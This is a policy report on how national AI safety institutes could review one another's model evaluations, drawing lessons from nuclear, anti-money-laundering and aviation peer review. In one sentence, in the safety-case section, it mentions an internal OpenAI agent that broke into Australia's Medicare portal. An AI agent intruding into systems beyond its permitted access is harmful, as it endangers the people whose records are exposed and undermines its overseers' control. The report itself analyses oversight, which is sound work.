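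*Safer together*, an article by The Future Society, compares three possible homes for a secretariat. Rotating it among members would share influence but lose experience at each handover. A permanent office in one country would be steadier but might look biased. The United Nations or the OECD could offer legitimacy but would respond more slowly to new risks. The article also recommends mutual recognition, so that a model tested by one institute gains credibility with all of them. But it warns that relying too heavily on partner institutes could be harmful if a diplomatic quarrel ended the cooperation. Britain had reason to heed that warning in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

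The members have since met about twice a year, but they still appear to have no secretariat. A secretariat would help with review, because somebody has to log notices and chase late replies. None of the three plans, however, has institutes examine one another's findings. Mutual recognition could even reduce scrutiny, and accepting a result unchecked would be risky given the nine-point gap between institutes' scores in the Network's pilot.

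### Certifying governments and convening their safety authorities

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries. To qualify, a country would need rules that met minimum standards. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) explains that the country would also have to enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. Each country's own regulator would deal with its companies, which would help protect trade secrets. Governments that lacked the staff could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

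International sanctions often fail because each government waits for the others to act. Trager and his co-authors suggest certifying countries only after they write the trade bans into their own laws. The bans would then apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

The organisation would review a country's whole system of oversight. Its experts might object that the United States does not require testing before release, but they would have no particular reason to ask whether CAISI had tested one model well. The threat of exclusion is also least believable against the United States, the country that matters most. Its voluntary testing would probably fail any standard that demanded enforceable rules, but few governments would ban goods made with American AI.

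International bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering already monitor whether countries adopt good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho and colleagues. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would go further and monitor companies and data centres. His International AI Agency would grow out of the Network in five stages:

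1. The institutes test the newest models.
2. They set up ways to share data and do joint research.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies and governments keep to them.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of large data centres.

The first checks would be simple, such as comparing what a company had published with what it had promised to publish. Countries would need the agency's certificate to import advanced chips. Belfield argues that institutes in effect create a standard when they agree on the best way to test for a danger and use it in their own countries. The members have since written such guidance, but it is voluntary and covers only automated tests.

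Critics saw too little agreement for such an agency. Belfield answered that the leading states already recognised AI as a possible threat to national security. They did, but two years later the US government treated that threat as a reason to test American models before its allies could.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for an international body to bring together domestic safety authorities. The authorities would commit to registering models, disclosing information, reporting incidents, and agreeing on contingency plans and "tripwires" (warning signs that set off a response). They would also work together to audit safety rules in different countries.

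Developers of models above a set level of capability would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check it with access to the company's staff, systems and records. This plan comes closer to peer review than the others in this group, because registration would tell authorities which models exist and a safety case would give them something specific to criticise. But the scientists proposed no deadline for comments and no duty to answer them. If the Japanese and American authorities disagreed about a safety case, nobody would be responsible for settling the dispute.

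A safety case can also mislead a reviewer who sees nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer might write one for using a model in its own research and another for offering it to the public. A foreign institute that received only the second would learn little about internal use, and the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal agent. A careful reader can find gaps in the argument but can't tell from the text whether the company ran its experiments correctly. To check that, inspectors would have to repeat the experiments or examine a log that nobody could have altered.

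### Power to stop a model

The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning each institute into an independent national regulator. Under its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a developer would need a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many. Applicants would submit plans for controlling the risks, including how they would shut the system down. Large data centres and companies that build on a licensed model would need their own licences. A safety board could order a model's shutdown.

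Foreign institutes would then have a formal decision to challenge, which they lack today. The French institute, for example, could object to a British training licence before the developer had spent most of the money. But ControlAI's brief does not give foreign regulators a part in the decision, and a company that was refused a licence in one country might train the same model in another.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the institutes would jointly set a threshold for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, and revise it over time. The institutes or other public bodies would test every model above the threshold during its development, with at least a partial view of its inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, and accredited private firms would audit the developer's security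 and management. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that its development paused.

The treaty does not specify how many institutes must agree before a pause, though the number would matter a great deal. Suppose three institutes test a model independently, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of judging a safe one dangerous.

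| Institutes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 94% | 14% |
| Any two | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% |

Real institutes would differ less than this because they share benchmarks and software, so they would make some of the same mistakes. The choice is also political. If one institute were enough to hold back a developer, a government could use its own against a foreign competitor, but if all had to agree, the developer's home government could protect the company by controlling a single vote.

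Scholefield and her co-authors expect that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. A government might then have to enforce a pause, or accept that none was needed, based on evidence its own experts had not seen.

Their review of earlier work also includes a disagreement about who has to prove what. Luca Righetti wants tests so convincing that a bad result would justify a pause, because a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make the developer prove that its model is safe, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how models reach their conclusions. The second approach would make a foreign reviewer's job much easier, because it might be enough to point out that the developer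 skipped an important test, whereas demonstrating a danger requires time with the model.

### The missing steps

In this table, "blank" means that the proposal does not specify the step.

| Proposal | What triggers notice | Who reviews | Evidence | Do comments bind? | After a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| *Safer together* | AI failures and breaches | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
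| Adan, Guest and Araujo | Blank | Blank | Some test results | Blank | Blank |
| Trager and colleagues | Certification of a country | An international organisation | The country's rules and how it enforces them | The certificate decides access to trade | A country that fails loses trade |
| IDAIS | Model registration, incidents, tripwires | Auditors and domestic authorities | Safety cases; company staff, systems and records | Blank between authorities | Blank between authorities |
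| Scholefield and colleagues | Training compute above a limit | Institutes or other public bodies | The model, including some of its inner workings | A finding of unacceptable risk leads to a pause | Blank between institutes |
| ControlAI | A licence application, to the home regulator only | The home regulator | The company's risk plans | Blank for foreign comments | Blank for foreign regulators |

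None of these proposals gives institutes notice of a counterpart's draft finding, a fixed period for comments and a right to a reply. A search of research papers found no other text that does. One may exist elsewhere, perhaps in an unpublished agreement between two institutes.

The stronger proposals have the clearest triggers, but governments would still have to agree on the thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found that compute limits in earlier proposals and laws ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations, a 100,000-fold difference. The institutes would also have to keep lowering their chosen limit as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

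### An illustrative 30-day review

The timetable below is an illustration for this report, and no institute has proposed it. It assumes that a developer provides a model 30 days before release, the longest period in the American framework of June 2026, and that the home government lets one foreign institute take part.

| Days | Step | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Home testing | The home institute runs its tests and drafts a finding |
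| 13 | Notice | The reviewer receives the draft, the test plan, the logs and access to the model |
| 14–22 | Foreign testing | The reviewer repeats a random sample of tasks and tries methods the first team neglected |
| 23–25 | Comment | The reviewer sends numbered objections, each with its evidence |
| 26–28 | Reply | The home institute accepts or rejects each objection in writing and corrects its finding |
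| 29–30 | Delivery | The developer receives the final finding and any remaining disagreement |

By UK AISI's estimates, 12 days is enough for automated tests and nine days for a smaller set, but neither institute could complete expert tests that take several weeks. The review does not delay release, but it uses days that the home institute could have spent on its own testing. Giving up those days might not be worthwhile if the model's main danger takes weeks of expert work to uncover.

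Two days is also too little time for a developer to repair a safeguard. The developer should therefore receive the draft on day 13, at the same time as the reviewer, so that it can start work on the clearest problems more than two weeks before release.

If the reviewer found a serious gap on day 25, the home institute would have time to rescore its logs or repeat a quick test, but not to start a new investigation. It could then publish its finding with the objection attached, or ask the developer to wait, though most institutes could not force a delay. This timetable is better suited to catching a faulty test than to giving a complete second opinion.

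The pace of releases is a greater problem. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released five models in 22 days: Mythos 5.1 on the 1st, GPT-6 Astra from the 3rd, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the 22nd. Under this timetable, CAISI would have spent the last days of August answering comments on the first two while testing the other three. A foreign institute reviewing all five would have been reviewing three at once from 5 to 16 September. The more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff in 2024, according to CSIS. If each model needed three testers, the reviews would have occupied nine people, or 30% to 45% of the staff of such an institute.

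Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could train frontier models, and each only once or twice a year. Companies can release several models from one training run, so institutes could reserve the full review for new runs and give the other releases a short automated test. They should not use the version number to decide which review a model gets. GPT-6.2 Astra is numbered like a minor update, but it got through a network test that UK AISI had expected to last for months.

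Earlier notice would help more than a longer review. The most capable models take months to train, and Belfield proposes that companies tell their government before they start. He also expects institutes to want to share these dates with one another. A foreign institute could then comment on the test plan while the developer was still training the model, and both institutes could spend the 30 days testing. The developer would have to trust the institutes with its training schedule, which competitors would want to know.

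### Secrecy, skill and political pressure

Adan, Guest and Araujo warn that developers might refuse voluntary testing if they knew a second government would see the results. CSIS adds that the law may prevent some institutes from sharing sensitive information about models. One answer is for reviewers to read the files at the institute that holds them. For example, two British testers could read the logs at CAISI's offices and take home only notes that CAISI had cleared.

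That would protect trade secrets reasonably well, but not classified results. Adan and his co-authors propose sharing methods for national security tests only among countries that already exchange intelligence. Britain, Canada and Australia would probably qualify, but Kenya might not. The IDAIS scientists asked for funding to develop techniques that would let a government check a developer's results without seeing its secrets. For now, a government that wants a serious review has to let some foreign reviewers see the evidence.

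Institutes differ in skill, which is a reason to choose reviewers carefully. CSIS found in 2024 that most institutes had around $10 million a year and the British one had about $65 million. An inexperienced reviewer who approves everything can make a poor test look better than it is. But a reviewer does not have to match the home institute in every subject. In the joint exercises, French and Canadian staff spotted problems in tests that Singapore had prepared. Institutes could specialise, as CSIS and The Future Society both suggest, with at least two covering each subject in case one withdraws.

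Political pressure is harder to deal with, because CAISI and UK AISI are both government bodies. ControlAI wants regulators to be independent, but few governments would give up control of a body that tests models for threats to national security. Foreign review offers some protection, because officials would find it riskier to soften a finding after colleagues abroad had read the draft and the logs.

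However, reviewers may also be influenced by their own governments' interests. UK AISI needs the US government's consent to test American models, so it has a reason to soften its criticism of CAISI's work. The Network could choose reviewers at random from the institutes with the right skills, and publish their comments and the replies after the model's release. Diplomats could still discourage criticism, but a reviewer who had ignored an obvious fault would have to explain why in public.

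### China's absence

China is not a member of the Network, although its companies build some of the strongest models outside the United States. Scholefield and colleagues consider both China and the United States essential to their treaty. If only the Network's members had to pause dangerous projects, Chinese developers could continue theirs, and American companies would use that as an argument against pausing.

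Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest admitting China as an associate member, without a vote or full access to shared material, or inviting particular Chinese organisations as observers. China had no official national institute when they wrote, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed a widely used testing platform, and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank within a government ministry, runs its own evaluations. The summit at Bletchley Park offers a precedent, because the British hosts invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others.

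Associate membership would let Chinese experts discuss methods, but the United States would be very unlikely to let them test its unreleased models, and China would probably be just as protective of its own. Plans that depend on independent regulators are also poorly suited to China, because its regulators answer to the Communist Party and local officials may shield companies that bring growth and prestige. Foreign governments would give more weight to tests that their own experts could repeat.

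Kimi K3 would also be a good first case for this kind of review, because its weights are public. A Chinese institute could repeat the part of the British and American assessment that used a public benchmark and send written objections, for example that the testers had set the model up badly and underestimated it. UK AISI and CAISI could then answer each point in writing. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model or a private method of attack.

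## The record of peer review in nuclear safety, finance and aviation

Many proposals for AI institutes borrow from nuclear safety, finance and aviation, where national regulators have examined one another's work for decades. In nuclear safety and aviation, accidents exposed problems that both the regulators and their foreign reviewers had missed. In finance, the reviewers themselves measured how far countries had improved their laws without improving their results.

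### Nuclear safety: 5,481 questions

The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in 1996 and has 98 parties. Of these, 37 have nuclear power plants, including plants that are still under construction or permanently shut down. The parties question one another in rounds. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives the timetable of the latest one:

1. Each party had to submit a national report on its safety measures by 1 September 2025.
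2. The others had until 15 December to send written questions and comments.
3. The party had to answer them by 16 March 2026.
4. In April, the parties met in Vienna for two weeks. They split into seven groups, each mixing countries that have nuclear plants with countries that have none, and most parties presented their reports and took further questions.
5. Each group agreed by consensus on a written review of every member's report.

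The parties sent 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. But 33 parties asked nothing, and the other 65 averaged 84 questions each. Thirteen parties filed no report and 11 did not attend the meeting. The parties acknowledged that poor participation limits the effectiveness of the review. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their failure to report probably did little direct harm to safety. Bangladesh's failure to respond to its questions is more worrying, because it is building its first plant.

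A high response rate does not show that the questions were hard or the answers good. The reviewers work mainly from what each country writes about itself. Each country also belongs to the group that reviews it, so under the consensus rule it has to accept the wording of its own review. The groups gave 229 commendations and 221 challenges or suggestions, and the parties noted that judgments varied between groups. By the meeting, only 12 countries had published their national reports on the convention's website. The other reports go online 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects.

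Afterwards, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, announced in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all the parties had agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations. That conclusion may be deserved, but the announcement doesn't show whether anyone had asked Lithuania a difficult question.

### Six days in Japan, 2007

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which hosts the convention's meetings, also sends teams of regulators to examine another country's regulator at that country's request. Ten senior regulators from nine countries visited Japan on one such mission from 25 to 30 June 2007, led by the head of the French nuclear authority. Some of them had made a preparatory visit in February, and the Japanese had supplied documents and a self-assessment. During the mission, the team interviewed officials, visited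 a nuclear plant and watched an inspection. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes this kind of mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other.

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any body that promoted nuclear energy. The IAEA's review team concluded that NISA already met this requirement and suggested only that Japanese law could make its independence clearer. The team also recommended clarifying how NISA divided its work with a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission.

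The team's advice on severe accidents was just as mild. Japanese law did not cover accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because the authorities thought preventive measures made the plants safe enough. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to them, but left this out of the five priorities in its summary, which included staffing and relations with industry. It was firmer about accidents and faults at foreign plants, which had usually not led to any countermeasures in Japan. It recommended that NISA use inspections and enforcement to make sure operators learned from them.

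In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. There is little evidence of what Japan had done with the team's advice by then. The best comes from Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, who said in 2016 that the 2007 mission had raised the issue of inspections and that Japan had never acted on it (Associated Press, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016). There appears to have been no follow-up mission before the accident.

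Even if Japan had followed all the advice, the accident might still have happened. The suggestion on severe accidents had no deadline and did not mention any particular measure, such as protecting backup generators from flooding. The reviewers may also have shared some of their hosts' assumptions, since guidelines for severe accidents were also voluntary at American plants at the time. The mission failed in two ways. The reviewers were lenient about the regulator's independence, and the Japanese ignored at least one of their criticisms.

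After the accident, Japan went much further than the 2007 team had asked. In early 2012, another IAEA team was still advising NISA to require full accident management programmes, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Japan's stress tests*. Later that year, the government abolished NISA and set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry. From 2013, the law required operators to prepare for severe accidents.

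The IAEA sent a new team for 12 days in January 2016. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team had found the new authority independent and transparent but in need of more skilled staff. The team also asked for stronger inspections, as the 2007 team had. This time the IAEA checked the results. A follow-up team in January 2020 found that Japan had made "considerable headway", and World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* listed inspections among the improvements. Japan had dealt with the weakness about 13 years after foreign colleagues pointed it out, following a disaster and a second review.

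### Finance: good laws, poor results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has 39 members, including the European Commission, and works with nine regional bodies that cover most other countries. Experts from several governments evaluate each country. They give it 40 ratings for technical compliance, which covers its laws and regulations, and 11 for effectiveness, which is what the country achieves with them. For example, a country may have a good law on recording who really owns a company, but its police may be unable to find the owner of a shell company.

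FATF (2022) collected the results for the 120 countries and territories evaluated since 2013. The table gives the average share of ratings in the top two of four grades.

| Group | Laws and regulations | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

On company ownership, 52% had adequate laws and only 9% were using them effectively.

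Timing explains part of the gap between what countries had enacted and what they achieved. FATF updated the scores for laws when countries reported improvements, but left the effectiveness scores unchanged from the original evaluation, sometimes years earlier. On the rule about assessing risks, these updates raised the share of countries with good marks from 51% to 75%. If they had raised it as much on every rule, the overall gap of 55 percentage points would have been about 31 points at the time of the evaluations, which is still large.

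In 2012, the overall score for laws was only 36%, and FATF credits its evaluations for the rise. FATF is judging its own work, and some governments might have changed their laws anyway, but the timing of national risk assessments supports the claim. FATF looked closely at 59 countries and found that nearly two-thirds had completed their national assessment of money-laundering risks in the year before the evaluators arrived. For more than half, it was their first. Governments were evidently preparing for the visit, though often too late for the police, banks and supervisors to make much use of the assessment.

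### How a public list adds pressure

FATF can also put a country on a public list. It considers doing so if the country refuses to take part in the process, if another member nominates it, or if it does badly enough in its evaluation. Any one of these results is bad enough:

- 20 or more poor ratings out of 40 for laws
- poor ratings on three or more of six essential rules, such as those on checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions
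- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 goals, with at least two of them low
- low effectiveness on at least six goals.

By listing a country, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) warns banks abroad that it is risky, so the country's companies may find it slower and more expensive to move money. To get off the list, the government has to complete all or nearly all of an agreed action plan. By 2022, FATF had publicly listed more than 80 countries and territories, and more than 60 of them had made the required changes and come off the list. This is the strongest evidence in any of the three fields that governments will act on a peer review when ignoring it costs them money.

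The pressure does not work equally well everywhere. In June 2022, the Cayman Islands had still not finished their plan although every deadline had passed, according to FATF's *Increased monitoring June 2022* (2022). FATF also chooses which countries to pursue partly by the amount of money in their economies, because many countries outside FATF would meet the third condition. The average country outside FATF had good marks on only 14% of the 11 effectiveness goals, which means poor marks on nine or ten.

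The list also rewards box-ticking. A government that expects 22 poor ratings for its laws can fall below the first threshold by passing laws that fix three of them before the evaluators arrive, even if nobody enforces the new laws. It could still be listed for poor effectiveness, but a parliament can pass a law in weeks, while improving effectiveness takes trained investigators, working courts and years of cases. FATF acknowledged in 2022 that many countries take a "tick box" approach and do not focus on results.

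FATF responded by planning more frequent evaluations that put more weight on each country's main risks and on specific follow-up actions. Its 2022–23 annual report repeated that "technical compliance is not enough" (FATF, 2024). Later regional results showed the same pattern. In 2022, the members of MONEYVAL, the European regional body, did very well on rules about legislation but were only moderately effective on average, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022*.

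### Aviation: accepting another country's approval

Mutual recognition saves aviation regulators a great deal of work. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a Boeing aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates that approval and looks more closely at selected parts of the design, rather than repeating the whole process. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that his agency had become less and less involved in FAA-approved projects under this agreement, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

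The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. It activated when it should not have on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing a total of 346 people.

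EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS to the Europeans as new or critical during the original validation. EASA saved time by concentrating on the riskiest parts of the design, but it depended on the Americans to identify them, which was a serious weakness in the arrangement.

### What the joint review found in Boeing's files

In 2019, the FAA asked a team to review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The team had an independent chairman and 28 members from nine foreign authorities, the FAA and NASA. None of the FAA members had worked on the original certification. Over about five months, the team met for a total of four weeks and spent two weeks reviewing certification documents and data held by Boeing.

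The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains why the European check had so little chance of working. EASA had trusted the FAA on MCAS, a system the FAA did not properly understand. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees. This is common and can be safe if the regulator supervises them well, but the FAA office in charge had too few experienced engineers. It had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently judge Boeing's work on it.

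Boeing had also changed MCAS during certification without updating all the safety documents. The draft pilot manual no longer described the system, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully know about it. The reviewers found that the FAA had followed its procedure for certifying modified versions of older aircraft, but the procedure was inadequate because it let Boeing assess the changed parts without analysing how they would all work together. The chairman wrote in his covering letter that complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

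The FAA did not require the reviewers to agree. Each could make recommendations, which the team grouped under 12 headings. No authority could block a point it disliked, which probably helped to keep the criticism sharp. The team included officials from Indonesia and China, so a foreign rival's regulators helped review an American company's confidential files.

The FAA limited the joint review to the aircraft's flight controls and kept it separate from the decision about when the aircraft could fly again. It did not have to accept the recommendations, although its own account of the aircraft's return included a section on the review (FAA, 2021). Congress tightened the law on aircraft certification in December 2020, but several other investigations had also criticised the FAA by then, so it is hard to say how much the joint review contributed.

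### What the Europeans then checked themselves

After the crashes, EASA stopped relying on the American approval and spent more than 20 months examining the aircraft. It began with MCAS and then moved on to the whole flight control system. Its staff flew test flights, used simulators, audited Boeing and the flight control computer's supplier, and questioned Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

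EASA also credits its review with finding that damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the tail without a command from the pilots. The original certification should have eliminated this risk, and Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service. In the simulator, EASA confirmed that one emergency procedure overloaded the crew, and the procedure was rewritten. Boeing also agreed to improve the system that measures the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

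EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Aviation Today's *European Commission Questions EASA Review 737 MAX Return Service Nears* (2021) described EASA's November draft order as nearly a replica of the American one, with two exceptions. Pilots in Europe could switch off a false stall warning that shakes the controls, and they could not use the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Two days before the clearance, Ky said that none of the comments on the draft had given EASA reason to make major changes.

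The two agencies worked on the changes together, so many of the European demands would have become part of the design before either agency issued its order. The close similarity of the two orders is therefore weak evidence of how much EASA contributed in its 20 months of work. The review was also not fully independent. Because of the pandemic, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure and planned to finish its own later.

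Ky said EASA would be more involved in future American projects. EASA kept its agreement with the United States, and it probably could not have repeated every American certification. Mutual recognition continued, but with more checking by the country accepting the approval.

### Conditions for a useful review

| Review | Main evidence | Published | Follow-up | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
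| Nuclear convention | The country's report and answers | Summary; most details only if the country does not object | Next round | Embarrassment |
| Japan, 2007 | Self-assessment, documents, interviews, one inspection | Yes | Apparently none before 2011 | Almost none |
| FATF | Laws, records and a visit | Yes | Regular progress reports | Possible listing |
| Joint review of the 737 MAX | Certification records held by Boeing | Yes | Left to the FAA | Public and political criticism |
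| EASA's own review | Design data, audits, simulators and flight tests | Yes | Further work by Boeing | No flights in Europe |

EASA's two reviews of the 737 MAX offer the clearest comparison, because the agency, the manufacturer and the broad safety rules were the same both times. In the first review, EASA relied on the FAA to point out what was important, and missed MCAS. In the second, EASA chose what to examine, collected evidence itself and could keep the aircraft grounded until Boeing answered. EASA also knew from two crashes where to start, so raw evidence does not fully explain the difference. But it also found a wiring fault that had played no part in either crash, which it attributes to looking beyond MCAS.

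The Japanese case suggests that formally independent reviewers can still be reluctant to embarrass a colleague. All ten outside reviewers came from other countries, so none had a career to protect in Japan. But the IAEA describes its missions partly as discussions among senior regulators, who will meet again at conferences and may host the next team. The joint aviation team had less reason to be polite, because hundreds of people had died, and its members did not have to agree on a common text.

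Publishing reviews and attaching a penalty will get governments to act, but they will improve whatever the reviewers measure. FATF's scores for laws more than doubled while results stayed poor. If the members of the AI institutes' Network ranked one another by how many steps of their testing guidance they had followed, they would probably complete their checklists thoroughly but learn less about whether the tests could find a dangerous ability.

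### Where AI institutes differ

The most obvious difference between aviation and AI is speed. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it almost five years later, so foreign regulators had plenty of time to ask questions. Under the American framework of June 2026, a developer may give the government up to 30 days. The joint aviation review took about five months, long enough for an AI developer to replace the model under review.

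Institutes could avoid this problem by reviewing each other's past work instead of a model awaiting release. The joint aviation team needed only two weeks with Boeing's files. Staff from the Japanese, French and Canadian institutes could spend a week at UK AISI, choose three completed evaluations at random and check the records behind them. They could return a year later to see what had changed. The review wouldn't help with the three models already evaluated, but it could help with later ones because institutes reuse their methods and software. The visitors would have to choose the evaluations themselves, or they would repeat EASA's mistake of letting their hosts decide what to examine.

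Peer review is easier in one respect for AI institutes than for nuclear or aviation regulators. An institute with access to a model can rerun a test in a few days, while a nuclear regulator can't cause a meltdown to check a safety study. Reviewers of AI institutes could therefore rely much less on documents and self-assessments.

The lack of a safety standard is harder to overcome. In 2007, the IAEA team listed each recommendation with the paragraph of the IAEA standard it was based on. FATF has its 40 rules, and aircraft regulators have detailed codes. AI institutes have agreed on how to run some automated tests, but not on how much risk is acceptable. A French reviewer could tell CAISI that it had tested a model badly, but if CAISI had tested it well and judged the risk tolerable, the reviewer would have no common rule for disputing that judgment.

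An agreed standard would help less than its supporters may expect. The team in Japan had a clear rule on independence but applied it leniently. The FAA followed its procedure for modified aircraft and still missed how the changes interacted. Developers also release modified versions of earlier models, and an institute that tested only the parts a developer described as new could miss such interactions too.

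Most institutes also have no power equivalent to grounding an aircraft or putting a country on a list. The EU AI Office comes closest to EASA's position, because it can restrict a model in its own market whatever the American authorities have concluded. UK AISI is more exposed than EASA was, since EASA could keep Boeing's aircraft out of Europe while it asked questions. If UK AISI's questions annoyed the US government, it could lose access to the next model.
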